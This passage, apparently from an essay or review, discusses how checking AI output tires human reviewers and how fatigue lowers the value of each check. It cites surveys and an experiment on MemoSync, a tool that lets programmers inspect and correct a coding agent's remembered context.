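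*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload, whatever the size of the code or the programmer's experience. The result probably differs because its participants had to understand existing code. While an assistant that writes code does a task for the programmer, one that explains code still leaves her to understand it, and she must also compare the explanation with her own view of the code.

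Surveys outside programming report similar complaints. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described strain from processing AI output and checking it repeatedly. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked overseeing AI to mental fatigue. Neither survey can isolate the effect of checking as cleanly as an experiment can.

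Fatigue affects whether a check is worth the time. If a tired reviewer still takes ten minutes to check an output but finds 20% of the errors instead of 40%, she spends twice as long for each error she catches. A manager who responds to a missed error by demanding that staff check everything may therefore get worse checks of the outputs that matter most. Staff would use the same hours better by checking the outputs that could do the most harm, plus a few chosen at random to avoid biasing the estimated error rate.

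People can oversee an automated system more closely without feeling that they are doing more work. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows programmers what a coding agent has remembered from earlier sessions and which of those memories it is using, and lets them correct it. In an experiment with 132 people, those with the tool monitored and corrected substantially more than those with two more ordinary memory systems, performed better, and reported no more workload. They had a short list of specific items to approve or change, which is much easier to check than a finished program.
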